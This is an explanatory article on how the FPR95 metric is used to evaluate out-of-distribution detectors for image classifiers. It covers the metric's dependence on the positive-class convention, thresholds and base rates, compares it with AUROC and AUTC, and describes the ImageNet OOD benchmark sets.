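# How FPR95 Is Used to Evaluate Out-of-Distribution Detection, and Where It Falls Short

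## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs that a trained model should decline to answer because they differ in kind from its training data. Image classifiers need it because they can normally answer only with a class they were trained on. For example, a neural network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has one output for each class and no output for "none of these". When shown a plant that belongs to none of the classes, it names one of the 1,000 anyway. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, selected 110 such plant classes from iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

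It may also do so with high confidence. For an image $x$ the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows. Because the exponential grows quickly, a moderate lead in one logit can give its class a probability close to 100%. In a 1,000-class network whose other logits are all equal, a lead of 5 gives the top class a probability of about 13%, and a lead of 10 gives it about 96%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

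An out-of-distribution detector checks each input to a classifier and either accepts it, so that the classifier's answer is used, or rejects it. Data of the kind the classifier was trained on is in-distribution (ID), and data the detector should reject is out-of-distribution (OOD).

### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. One is a score $S(x)$, a single number per image, higher when the image looks more like ID data. The other is a threshold $\gamma$:

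$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{accept: return the predicted class} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{reject: return no class} & \text{if } S(x) < \gamma \end{cases}$$

Raising the threshold $\gamma$ rejects more OOD images but also more ID images. Researchers usually set $\gamma$ so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, passes. This requires no OOD images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) count that as an advantage in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, because nobody knows in advance what OOD images a deployed system will receive.

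Only the order of the scores matters when comparing detectors, so applying a strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, to every score gives the same results if the threshold is transformed too. Papers differ on the sign of the score. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a high score to mark an image as OOD, so one has to negate the score to get the rule above.

### New classes and altered images

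An image can differ from the training data in its class or in its appearance. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls these label-space shift and input-space shift. The unlisted plant is an example of label-space shift. Any class the classifier predicts for it is wrong, because its true class is not among the 1,000. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of input-space shift. The classifier was trained on images of dogs, but it may or may not classify this one correctly.

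Much of the literature uses "semantic shift" for new classes and "covariate shift" for altered images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines both formally. In semantic shift, the training and test sets share no labels. In covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. A drawing of an unlisted plant would show both shifts.

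In statistics, "label shift" means a change in how often each class occurs, while the appearance of each class stays the same. It doesn't mean that new classes appear, as the name might suggest. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs encounters label shift if nine out of ten animals it sees after deployment are dogs.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier passes an image through many layers. The second-to-last (penultimate) layer produces a list of numbers called features, 2,048 of them in the widely used network ResNet-50, and a final linear layer combines these into logits. The detectors below are all post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier without retraining it. They differ mainly in which of these quantities they use.

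Some use the outputs alone. The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a detector score: $S(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$. The Energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm:

$$S_{\text{Energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The Energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier for small photographs of objects gave an ID image and an OOD image MSP values of 1.0 and 0.99, but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. GEN computes a generalised entropy from the softmax probabilities, so it is sensitive to how probability is spread over the leading classes as well as to the highest probability.

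Feature-based detectors ask how far an image lies from the training images in feature space. The Mahalanobis detector, as Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set it out, estimates a mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of the image, its score is the negative distance to the nearest class mean, where the covariance matrix corrects for directions in which features naturally vary a lot:

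$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before doing the same calculation. Müller and Hein do this because, on some networks, the vector's length largely determined the score, so out-of-distribution images with short feature vectors went undetected. KNN, by Sun, Ming and colleagues, also normalises the features but makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Its score is the negative distance to the $k$-th nearest training image.

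ViM uses both features and logits. It measures the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which training features vary most, rescales that length to the size of a typical top logit, and treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class. With the sign turned so that ID images score higher, ViM is equivalent to the Energy score minus this extra logit.

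ReAct and ASH change the activations (the values that a layer passes on) and then apply an existing score, by default Energy. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that out-of-distribution images tend to produce a few very large activations in the penultimate layer, so ReAct caps every activation at a fixed limit. ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), instead sets the smallest activations in a late layer to zero. This removes most of the layer's activations, up to 90%, and the main variants then scale up the rest or replace them all with one constant.

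*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) proposes GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients as the score. These gradients measure how strongly a loss computed on the image would change the network's weights.

### Ten images, one threshold, then all of them

Testing a detector requires images already known to be ID or OOD. Djurisic and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers train a classifier on ID data, freeze it, feed it OOD images, compute a score from the model, and apply a metric. Evaluations of ImageNet classifiers conventionally use the whole ImageNet validation set as ID data and other datasets, most often iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, as OOD data.

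The metrics are easiest to follow on a small example. The five ID images and five OOD images below have invented scores, listed in descending order. The threshold is 0.55.

| Image | Status | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ostrich | ID | 0.95 | accept |
| Goldfish | ID | 0.90 | accept |
| Forest | OOD | 0.85 | accept |
| School bus | ID | 0.80 | accept |
| Ice cream | ID | 0.60 | accept |
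| Unlisted plant | OOD | 0.50 | reject |
| Violin | ID | 0.40 | reject |
| Iceberg | OOD | 0.30 | reject |
| Another unlisted plant | OOD | 0.20 | reject |
| Surface texture | OOD | 0.10 | reject |

With ID as the positive class, the ten decisions fall into a confusion table:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
| OOD | 1 false positive | 4 true negatives |

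The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that it accepts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{1}{5} = 20\%$$

Each rate has its own denominator, so, unlike accuracy, neither depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images in the test. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that if one kind of image greatly outnumbers the other, a detector that always guesses the more common kind gets high accuracy without telling the two apart.

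Both rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold above 0.95, the detector rejects every image. As the threshold falls, the detector accepts the images one at a time, in the order of the table. Plotting the TPR against the FPR after each image gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each ID image moves the curve up by 20 percentage points, and each OOD image moves it right by the same amount. The curve rises to a TPR of 40% (ostrich, goldfish), moves right for the forest, rises to 80% (school bus, ice cream), moves right for the first plant, reaches 100% with the violin and then runs flat to the corner. A perfect detector's curve would reach a TPR of 100% while the FPR was still zero, then run flat to the corner.

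AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Here it is

$$0.2 \times (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84$$

or 84%. The same number comes from counting pairs. There are 25 ways to pick one ID image and one OOD image, and the ID image has the higher score in 21 of them. The four exceptions are the school bus, the ice cream and the violin against the forest, and the violin against the first plant. So AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image (ties would count half), and a detector that scores at random gets 50%.

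AUROC covers all thresholds, but a system in use has to choose one. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. Huang and Li used it to show why results on small problems need not carry over to ImageNet. They trained a network on random subsets of the ImageNet classes and scored out-of-distribution images with MSP. At a TPR of 95%, the detector accepted 17.34% of these images with 50 classes and 76.94% with all 1,000.

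Some papers treat OOD as the positive class, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors. This changes which images TPR and FPR count. AUROC stays the same, because swapping the classes and negating the scores preserves every pairwise comparison.

### Rejecting new classes, or rejecting mistakes

The table above counts the rejected violin as an error by the detector, but whether it is one depends on what the detector is for. If the classifier had labelled the violin a cello, the rejection would have kept a wrong answer from the user.

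Yang and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In new-class detection, an image is OOD if its class is outside the training set, regardless of the classifier's answer, so the detector should accept the violin even if the classifier mislabels it. In failure detection, the detector should reject every image the classifier gets wrong and accept every image it gets right. It should still reject unlisted plants, because any label for them is wrong, but it should reject a blurred dog only if the classifier mislabels it.

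Changing the task can change a detector's results even when its scores stay the same. If the detector should now reject the mislabelled violin, and the classifier is right about the other four ID images, the threshold of 0.55 accepts all four images it should accept and one of the six it should reject. The TPR rises from 80% to 100% and the FPR falls from 20% to about 17%. AUROC rises from 84% to about 92%, since 22 of the 24 new pairs are in the right order.

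The two tasks have different uses. A system that collects data for new categories, or that keeps learning after deployment, has to find new classes, and finding a mislabelled violin does not help it do that. Someone who relies on the classifier's answers mostly wants to avoid wrong ones. However, Yang and colleagues observe that papers that test new-class detection have often given the prevention of failures as their motive.

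Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper, which circulated in 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2017, used MSP to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP reached an AUROC of 93% at telling correct from incorrect predictions and 95% at telling the test images from scene photographs. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, it reached 87% and 91%. For the comparison with scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel counted all the test images as ID, including those the classifier got wrong, and the conventional evaluation on ImageNet does the same.

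The terminology is still not settled. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "misclassification (failure) detection" only for errors on ID data, which excludes the unlisted plant. It treats selective classification, in which a model abstains when its confidence is too low, as a separate task that is also limited to the training distribution. Yang and colleagues use "failure detection" more broadly, for errors on familiar classes, on altered images of those classes and on classes the network never learned, such as the plant's.

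## How FPR95 is computed and what it leaves out

To compute FPR95, an evaluator scores every ID test image and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of those scores, so that 95% of the ID images score above it. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also score above the threshold. With the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set as ID data, the threshold lies just above the 2,500 lowest scores. If 2,500 of 10,000 OOD images score above the threshold, FPR95 is 25%.

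Only five of the ten invented images in the previous section are ID, so no threshold can accept exactly 95% of them. Accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, and the highest threshold that does this is the lowest ID score, the violin's 0.40. Two of the five OOD images, the forest (0.85) and the first unlisted plant (0.50), also score above 0.40, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

For large test sets the calculation fits in one line. Let $F_{\text{ID}}(s)$ be the share of ID images that score below $s$, and $F_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ the same share for OOD images. Then

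$$\text{FPR95} = 1 - F_{\text{OOD}}\left(F_{\text{ID}}^{-1}(0.05)\right)$$

The inner term is the threshold. $F_{\text{OOD}}$ gives the share of OOD images rejected at that threshold, and subtracting this from one gives the share accepted. If a score carries no information about whether an image is ID or OOD, both groups have the same distribution of scores and FPR95 is 95%. This is its chance level, compared with 50% for AUROC.

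The ID scores enter the formula only through their 5th percentile. The other 95% could lie anywhere above the threshold without changing the result. On the ROC curve, FPR95 is the horizontal position at which the curve reaches a height of 95%, and this pins down AUROC only loosely. Suppose FPR95 is $f$. To the left of $f$ the curve is at most 0.95 high, and to the right it is at least 0.95 high, so

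$$0.95\,(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - 0.05f$$

An FPR95 of 25% is therefore compatible with any AUROC from about 71% to about 99%.

### Where the metric came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report FPR95 in 2016. They used AUROC and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because neither requires a choice of threshold. (Precision is the share of images labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is another name for the TPR.)

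FPR95 seems to have entered the field in June 2017 with the detector ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) defined "FPR at 95% TPR" as the probability that an OOD example is classified as ID when the TPR is 95%. ODIN modifies MSP by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and by changing each pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The pixel change tends to raise ID scores more than OOD scores, which widens the gap between them. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from TinyImageNet as OOD images, ODIN lowered FPR95 from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%.

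In February 2018, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* reported the FPR at 95% TPR as one of "the established metrics for this task". The 95% level is a convention, and Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) that some papers use 80% instead. Others report the true negative rate at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95.

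The original ODIN results show that a large improvement in FPR95 can come with little or no improvement in other metrics. On a second network trained on CIFAR-10, with shrunken TinyImageNet images as OOD data, ODIN cut FPR95 from 45.6% with MSP to 25.5%. AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%, and AUPR with ID as the positive class fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%.

A stranger case is Gaussian noise shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100. MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% but an FPR95 of 99.2%, which is worse than the 95% expected by chance. For both figures to hold, the noise images must have scored within a fairly narrow band. The AUROC means that a noise image outscored about 16% of the ID images on average. The FPR95 threshold lies at the 5th percentile of ID scores, just below most of that band, so nearly all the noise was accepted as ID. A somewhat higher threshold would probably have rejected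 much of the noise, but also more ID images.

### One name, two rates

So far ID has been the positive class. If OOD is the positive class instead, "true positive" means a rejected OOD image and "false positive" means a rejected ID image. FPR95 then becomes the share of ID images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images:

$$\text{FPR95 (OOD positive)} = F_{\text{ID}}\left(F_{\text{OOD}}^{-1}(0.95)\right)$$

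In the ten-image example, catching at least 95% of the OOD images means catching all five, so the threshold must be above the forest's score of 0.85. That threshold also rejects the school bus, the ice cream and the violin, so this version of FPR95 is 60% rather than 40%.

Liang and colleagues treated ID as positive, as do most later papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. OpenOOD has used both conventions. In the paper on the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that they "consider ID samples as positive". Version 1.5 treats OOD as positive, and Zhang and colleagues cite the baseline paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent, although that paper calls the ID examples positive in its image experiments and reports AUPR with each class as positive. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures between the two versions would have to check the evaluation code to see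 whether the calculation changed along with the wording.

Software libraries also differ in which class they treat as positive. The evaluation code in detectors labels ID images 1 and OOD images 0, then computes the FPR at a TPR of 0.95. Torch-Uncertainty computes recall over the OOD examples and divides the false positives by the number of ID examples. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that, because of this difference, FPR95 is not the same metric in the first OpenOOD paper as in the ViM paper.

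*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive" in both senses. The paper trains detectors for altered images of known classes. In positive-unlabelled learning, the training data consist of labelled positives, which here are ID images, and an unlabelled mixture. For FPR95, however, the altered images are the positives, so the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and the false positives are ID images. The method's FPR95 of 9.69% on the subtler alterations of ImageNet therefore means that it wrongly flags about one in ten ID images.

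The bounds on AUROC hold whichever class is treated as positive, so readers can use them to find errors in published tables. For a nearest-neighbour baseline on artificially generated satellite images, Gabetni and colleagues report an AUROC of 58.86% and an FPR95 of 13.91%. An FPR95 that low requires an AUROC of at least 81.8%, so the two figures cannot come from the same ROC curve.

### Two detectors that change places

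The choice of positive class can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that two detectors produce normally distributed scores:

| | ID scores | OOD scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | mean 2, standard deviation 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Detector B | mean 3.162, standard deviation 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 2 |

For normal scores, AUROC depends only on the difference between the means relative to the combined spread. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

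$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2}}\right)$$

For A the fraction is $2/\sqrt{2}$ and for B it is $3.162/\sqrt{5}$. Both equal 1.414, so both detectors have an AUROC of 92.1%.

Now take ID as positive. The 5th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so A's threshold is 0.355 and B's is 1.517:

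$$\text{FPR95}_A = 1 - \Phi(0.355) = 36.1\%, \qquad \text{FPR95}_B = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.517}{2}\right) = 22.4\%$$

With OOD as positive, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the OOD mean, which is 1.645 for A and 3.290 for B. The share of ID images below it is

$$\text{FPR95}_A = \Phi(1.645 - 2) = 36.1\%, \qquad \text{FPR95}_B = \Phi(3.290 - 3.162) = 55.1\%$$

B is clearly better than A under one convention and clearly worse under the other. Its OOD scores are widely spread, so a few OOD images score very high. These don't affect the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, because that threshold depends only on the ID scores. But to catch 95% of the OOD images, B's threshold has to be above the average ID score, which rejects more than half of the ID images. A's ID and OOD scores have the same spread, so its two figures agree.

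The same thing happens in simulations by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who compared hypothetical detectors with the same AUROC, 84.68%. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD images, one detector wrongly rejected 60.8% of the ID images and another rejected 46.3%. When it was set to accept 95% of the ID images instead, the first missed 46.5% of the OOD images and the second missed 80.1%.

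Even with ID as positive throughout, the ranking of A and B depends on the chosen TPR:

| TPR | FPR of A | FPR of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 36.1% | 22.4% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

The two ROC curves cross at a TPR of almost exactly 80%, so the detectors would appear equally good in a paper that reports the FPR at 80% TPR. If rejecting half of the ID images is acceptable, A is the better choice. FPR95 ranks the detectors correctly for someone who wants to keep 95% of the ID images, but the ranking may not hold for other needs.

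### How often OOD images turn up

Because FPR95 doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images, it cannot by itself tell a user what a rejection is worth.

Take a detector with an FPR95 of 25% and a stream of 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. The detector rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495, and 75% of the 100 OOD images, which is 75. Of its 570 rejections, only about 13% are OOD. The same detector looks very different when OOD images are more common:

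| OOD share of inputs | ID images rejected | OOD images rejected | OOD share of rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 495 | 75 | 13% |
| 10% | 450 | 750 | 63% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,750 | 94% |

If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, the last column is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

A better detector helps little when $\pi$ is small. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 OOD images in the first row but still reject 495 ID images, because the threshold is set to reject 5% of them. Only 17% of the rejected images would be OOD.

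When OOD images are that rare, a user would probably prefer a lower threshold. At a TPR of 99.5%, a detector rejects only about 50 of the 9,900 ID images. Detector A would then catch 28 of the 100 OOD images and detector B would catch 62. OOD images would make up 36% of A's rejections and 55% of B's, compared with 11% and 14% at a TPR of 95%. FPR95 ranks the detectors correctly here but gives little idea of how much the choice between them matters.

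Other metrics build in an assumption about how often OOD inputs occur. The detection error that Liang and colleagues report alongside FPR95 averages the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted, which gives the overall error rate if half of all inputs are OOD. For the CIFAR-10 network and TinyImageNet crops, ODIN reduced it from 19.9% to 4.7%. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, ODIN would reduce the overall error at the same thresholds from 5.3% to 5.0%, because nearly all the errors would be rejected ID images.

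AUPR also depends on the frequency of OOD inputs, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it alongside AUROC. But it uses the frequency in the test set. In their comparison of CIFAR-10 with scene photographs, 67% of the images were OOD, so the resulting AUPR doesn't apply to a system where OOD images are rare.

FPR95 also treats all rejected ID images the same, whether or not the classifier labeled them correctly. It doesn't show how the rejected 5% are spread across classes either. A detector could reject half the images in each of 100 ImageNet classes and none in the other 900, and its TPR would still be 95%.

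### Where the threshold comes from

The benchmark sets the threshold on the ID test images, so the TPR is 95% by construction. A deployed system's threshold has to be set beforehand on other images, so its TPR in use may differ from 95%.

If the later images resemble the ones used to set the threshold, their TPR should be close to 95%. With a threshold set on $m$ ID images, the TPR on new images varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/m}$. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set for tuning, and for that number the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points.

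The larger risk is that the ID images change. Suppose a worse camera lowers all of detector A's ID scores by 0.5 and leaves its OOD scores unchanged. With the old threshold of 0.355, the detector still accepts 36.1% of the OOD images, but it now rejects 12.6% of the ID images instead of 5%. Rerunning the benchmark on the new images would lower the threshold to −0.145 to keep the TPR at 95%, giving an FPR95 of 55.8%. Both results reflect the deterioration, but users of the deployed system would experience it as more rejected ID images, and FPR95 fixes that rejection rate at 5%.

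Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to a different common practice, changing the threshold from one OOD test set to the next, because a deployed system uses one threshold for every input. Whether the threshold changes depends on which class is treated as positive. If OOD is positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images, so it must be recalculated for each OOD dataset. It stays the same if ID is positive, because it then depends only on the ID scores. The paper treats OOD as positive, and one of the alternatives it recommends is to fix the threshold so that 95% of the ID images pass, then report the share of OOD images missed, which is FPR95 with ID as positive under another name.

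Their experiment shows that tailoring the threshold to an OOD dataset can hide how many OOD images a detector misses when it has to accept most ID images. They tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD images. When they chose the threshold for SVHN so that ODIN rejected ID images and accepted OOD images at the same rate, both error rates were 18.5%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, ODIN missed 50.9% of the house numbers. With TinyImageNet as OOD data, it missed 4.3% at the same threshold, matching the figure in the ODIN paper.

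Some detectors also have settings besides the threshold. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and chose the ODIN temperature and pixel change that minimised FPR95 on them. MSP has no settings to tune, so only ODIN benefited from tuning on OOD data. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed unimportant. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think that tuning on test data leads to overoptimistic results, and OpenOOD v1.5 tunes on separate OOD images whose classes don't occur in the OOD test sets.

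### AUTC and the distance between scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider it a weakness that FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. They imagine two detectors that both separate ID from OOD images perfectly. The first gives the two groups scores that are far apart, and the second gives them scores that almost touch. Both have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. A slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors with the second detector, so the researchers would rather deploy the first.

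Their proposed metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), gives a better score to the detector with the wider gap. It requires scores between 0 and 1, where a high score marks an image as OOD. One curve plots the share of ID images wrongly rejected at each threshold from 0 to 1, and a second plots the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, and lower is better. The detector with the wider gap gets 5.2% and the other gets 42.7%.

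There is a simpler way to write this. For a score between 0 and 1, the area under the curve that gives the share of images above each threshold is just the mean score. The first area is therefore the mean ID score $m_{\text{ID}}$, and the second is one minus the mean OOD score $m_{\text{OOD}}$:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + m_{\text{ID}} - m_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

So AUTC measures the distance between two means. It ignores the spread of the scores, and therefore how much the two groups overlap. In the same simulations, a detector with an AUROC of 84.7% gets an AUTC of 32.4%, which is better than the 42.7% of the detector that makes no ordering errors.

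AUTC and FPR95 can also rank real detectors differently. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a detector that changes how the network is trained so that its output reflects distance from the training data. On TinyImageNet, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% against 33.6%. But when each threshold was set to accept 95% of the ID images, SNGP missed 14.1% of the OOD images and ODIN missed 4.3%.

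AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a detector gives every ID image a score of 0.45 and every OOD image 0.55, for an AUTC of 45%. An increasing function that maps 0.45 to 0.05 and 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the AUTC to 5% without changing the order of any two images. This rescaling doesn't make the detector more robust. If blur moved an ID image from 0.45 to the threshold at 0.5, it would still move the image to the rescaled threshold, because the function stretches the blur's effect along with the gap. Scores such as Energy and Mahalanobis have no fixed range, so their AUTC depends on how they are scaled to fit between 0 and 1.

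Humblot-Renaux and colleagues name two further limits of AUTC. Pushing all scores towards 0 or 1 can conflict with calibration, where a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance that the image is OOD. AUTC also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although one may do more harm than the other. They recommend AUTC as a supplement to error rates at a fixed threshold, and they leave open whether a wider gap between scores makes detection more robust in practice. Their concern about thresholds is fair, but measuring errors at a threshold fixed in advance addresses it more directly than AUTC does.

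### How precise the number is

FPR95 is computed from a finite sample of OOD images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this affects FPR95 on their benchmark, which contains only 655 OOD images.

Fix the threshold, and suppose that the detector would accept a share $p$ of all the images in the population from which the OOD test images come. For each test image, write 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The measured FPR95 is the average of $n$ such values. Each value has variance $p(1-p)$, so if the images are independent draws, the average has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Taking the square root gives

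$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

For 655 images, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1.95 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. For 10,000 images, the standard error is at most half a point. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger OOD datasets. Within each dataset, the standard deviation of FPR95 across subsets was between 1.39 and 1.80 points.

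The derivation treats the threshold as fixed, but it is estimated from the ID images. An error in the threshold changes FPR95 in proportion to the ratio of OOD to ID score density near the threshold. For detector A, this ratio is about 3.6, so a TPR error of 0.1 points changes the FPR by 0.36 points. A TPR error of 0.1 points is typical with the 48,365 ID images that Rozumnyi and colleagues use, and it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty from 655 OOD images. With only 1,000 ID images, the threshold would contribute 2.5 points and become the larger source of error.

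Comparing two detectors requires a different calculation, because both score the same images and tend to fail on many of the same ones. The uncertainty in the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. For ResNet-50, the best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k beat the runner-up by 2.1 points, or about 14 images. If the two disagreed on only those 14 images, and the winner was right on all of them, the lead would be unlikely to be due to chance. If they disagreed on 140 images, and the winner was right on 77 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two FPR95 values alone. Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the same images also makes the winner's FPR95 look slightly better than it should.

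All of this concerns a single population of OOD images. A larger sample brings the measured FPR95 closer to that population's $p$, but $p$ differs between datasets. In the subset experiment, the standard deviation of FPR95 between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points, depending on the detector, which was far larger than the variation between subsets of the same dataset.

The images within a dataset may not be independent either, if the goal is to measure how a detector handles new classes in general. The 10,000 iNaturalist images come from just 110 plant classes, about 91 per class, and a detector that accepts one image of a class will tend to accept others of the same class. If the correlation between two images of a class is 0.1, the 10,000 images carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the largest possible standard error rises from 0.5 to 1.6 points. Adding more images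 of the same 110 classes would barely reduce it. Nor would it correct for labeling errors. If a fixed share of the "OOD" images contain ID objects, FPR95 is off by the same amount however many images there are.

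## The iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures test sets

Most of the OOD images in ImageNet evaluations come from a benchmark that Huang and Li put together in 2021 to test MOS, a detector of their own. It has four parts:

| Test set | Images | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | plants of 110 species |
| SUN | 10,000 | scenes from 50 categories |
| Places | 10,000 | scenes from 50 categories |
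| Textures | 5,640 | surfaces and objects with 47 kinds of pattern |

SUN and Places365, the source of the Places set, are large collections of photographs sorted by the kind of place they show. To avoid overlap with ImageNet-1K, Huang and Li picked categories they considered absent from its 1,000 classes. From iNaturalist they took species such as the raspberry and the California juniper, and from SUN and Places they took categories such as marsh and rice paddy. They used all of Textures, whose labels describe patterns, such as "striped" and "bubbly", rather than objects.

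Choosing categories is far less work than checking 35,640 images, but a category name describes only the main subject of a photograph. A picture filed under "sky" can contain an aeroplane, which is something ImageNet has a class for.

### Scenes make up half the average

Papers usually summarise the benchmark by averaging the four FPR95 values. SUN and Places contain many of the same kinds of scene. Of the 50 categories in each, 38 have the same name, from badlands to wheat field, and the waterfall category in Places corresponds to three categories in SUN. Half of the average therefore measures how a detector handles scenes, nearly all of them outdoors. Lowering FPR95 by four points on both scene sets lowers the average by two points, while the same improvement on the plants in iNaturalist lowers it by one.

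Huang and Li's own results show how similar the two scene sets are (FPR95 in %):

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| ODIN | 62.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 52.2 | 81.7 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 71.0 |
| KL Matching | 27.4 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 49.7 | 54.3 |
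| MOS | 9.3 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 40.0 |

KL Matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. MOS sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals and artifacts, and gives each group an extra output called "others". An ID image should get a low "others" score in at least one group, and an OOD image should get a high one in all eight.

The six detectors rank in the same order on SUN and Places, except that Energy and KL Matching swap positions. The order on Textures is very different. Mahalanobis is second there, though it is last on SUN and Places, and KL Matching has an FPR95 almost 11 points lower than that of MOS.

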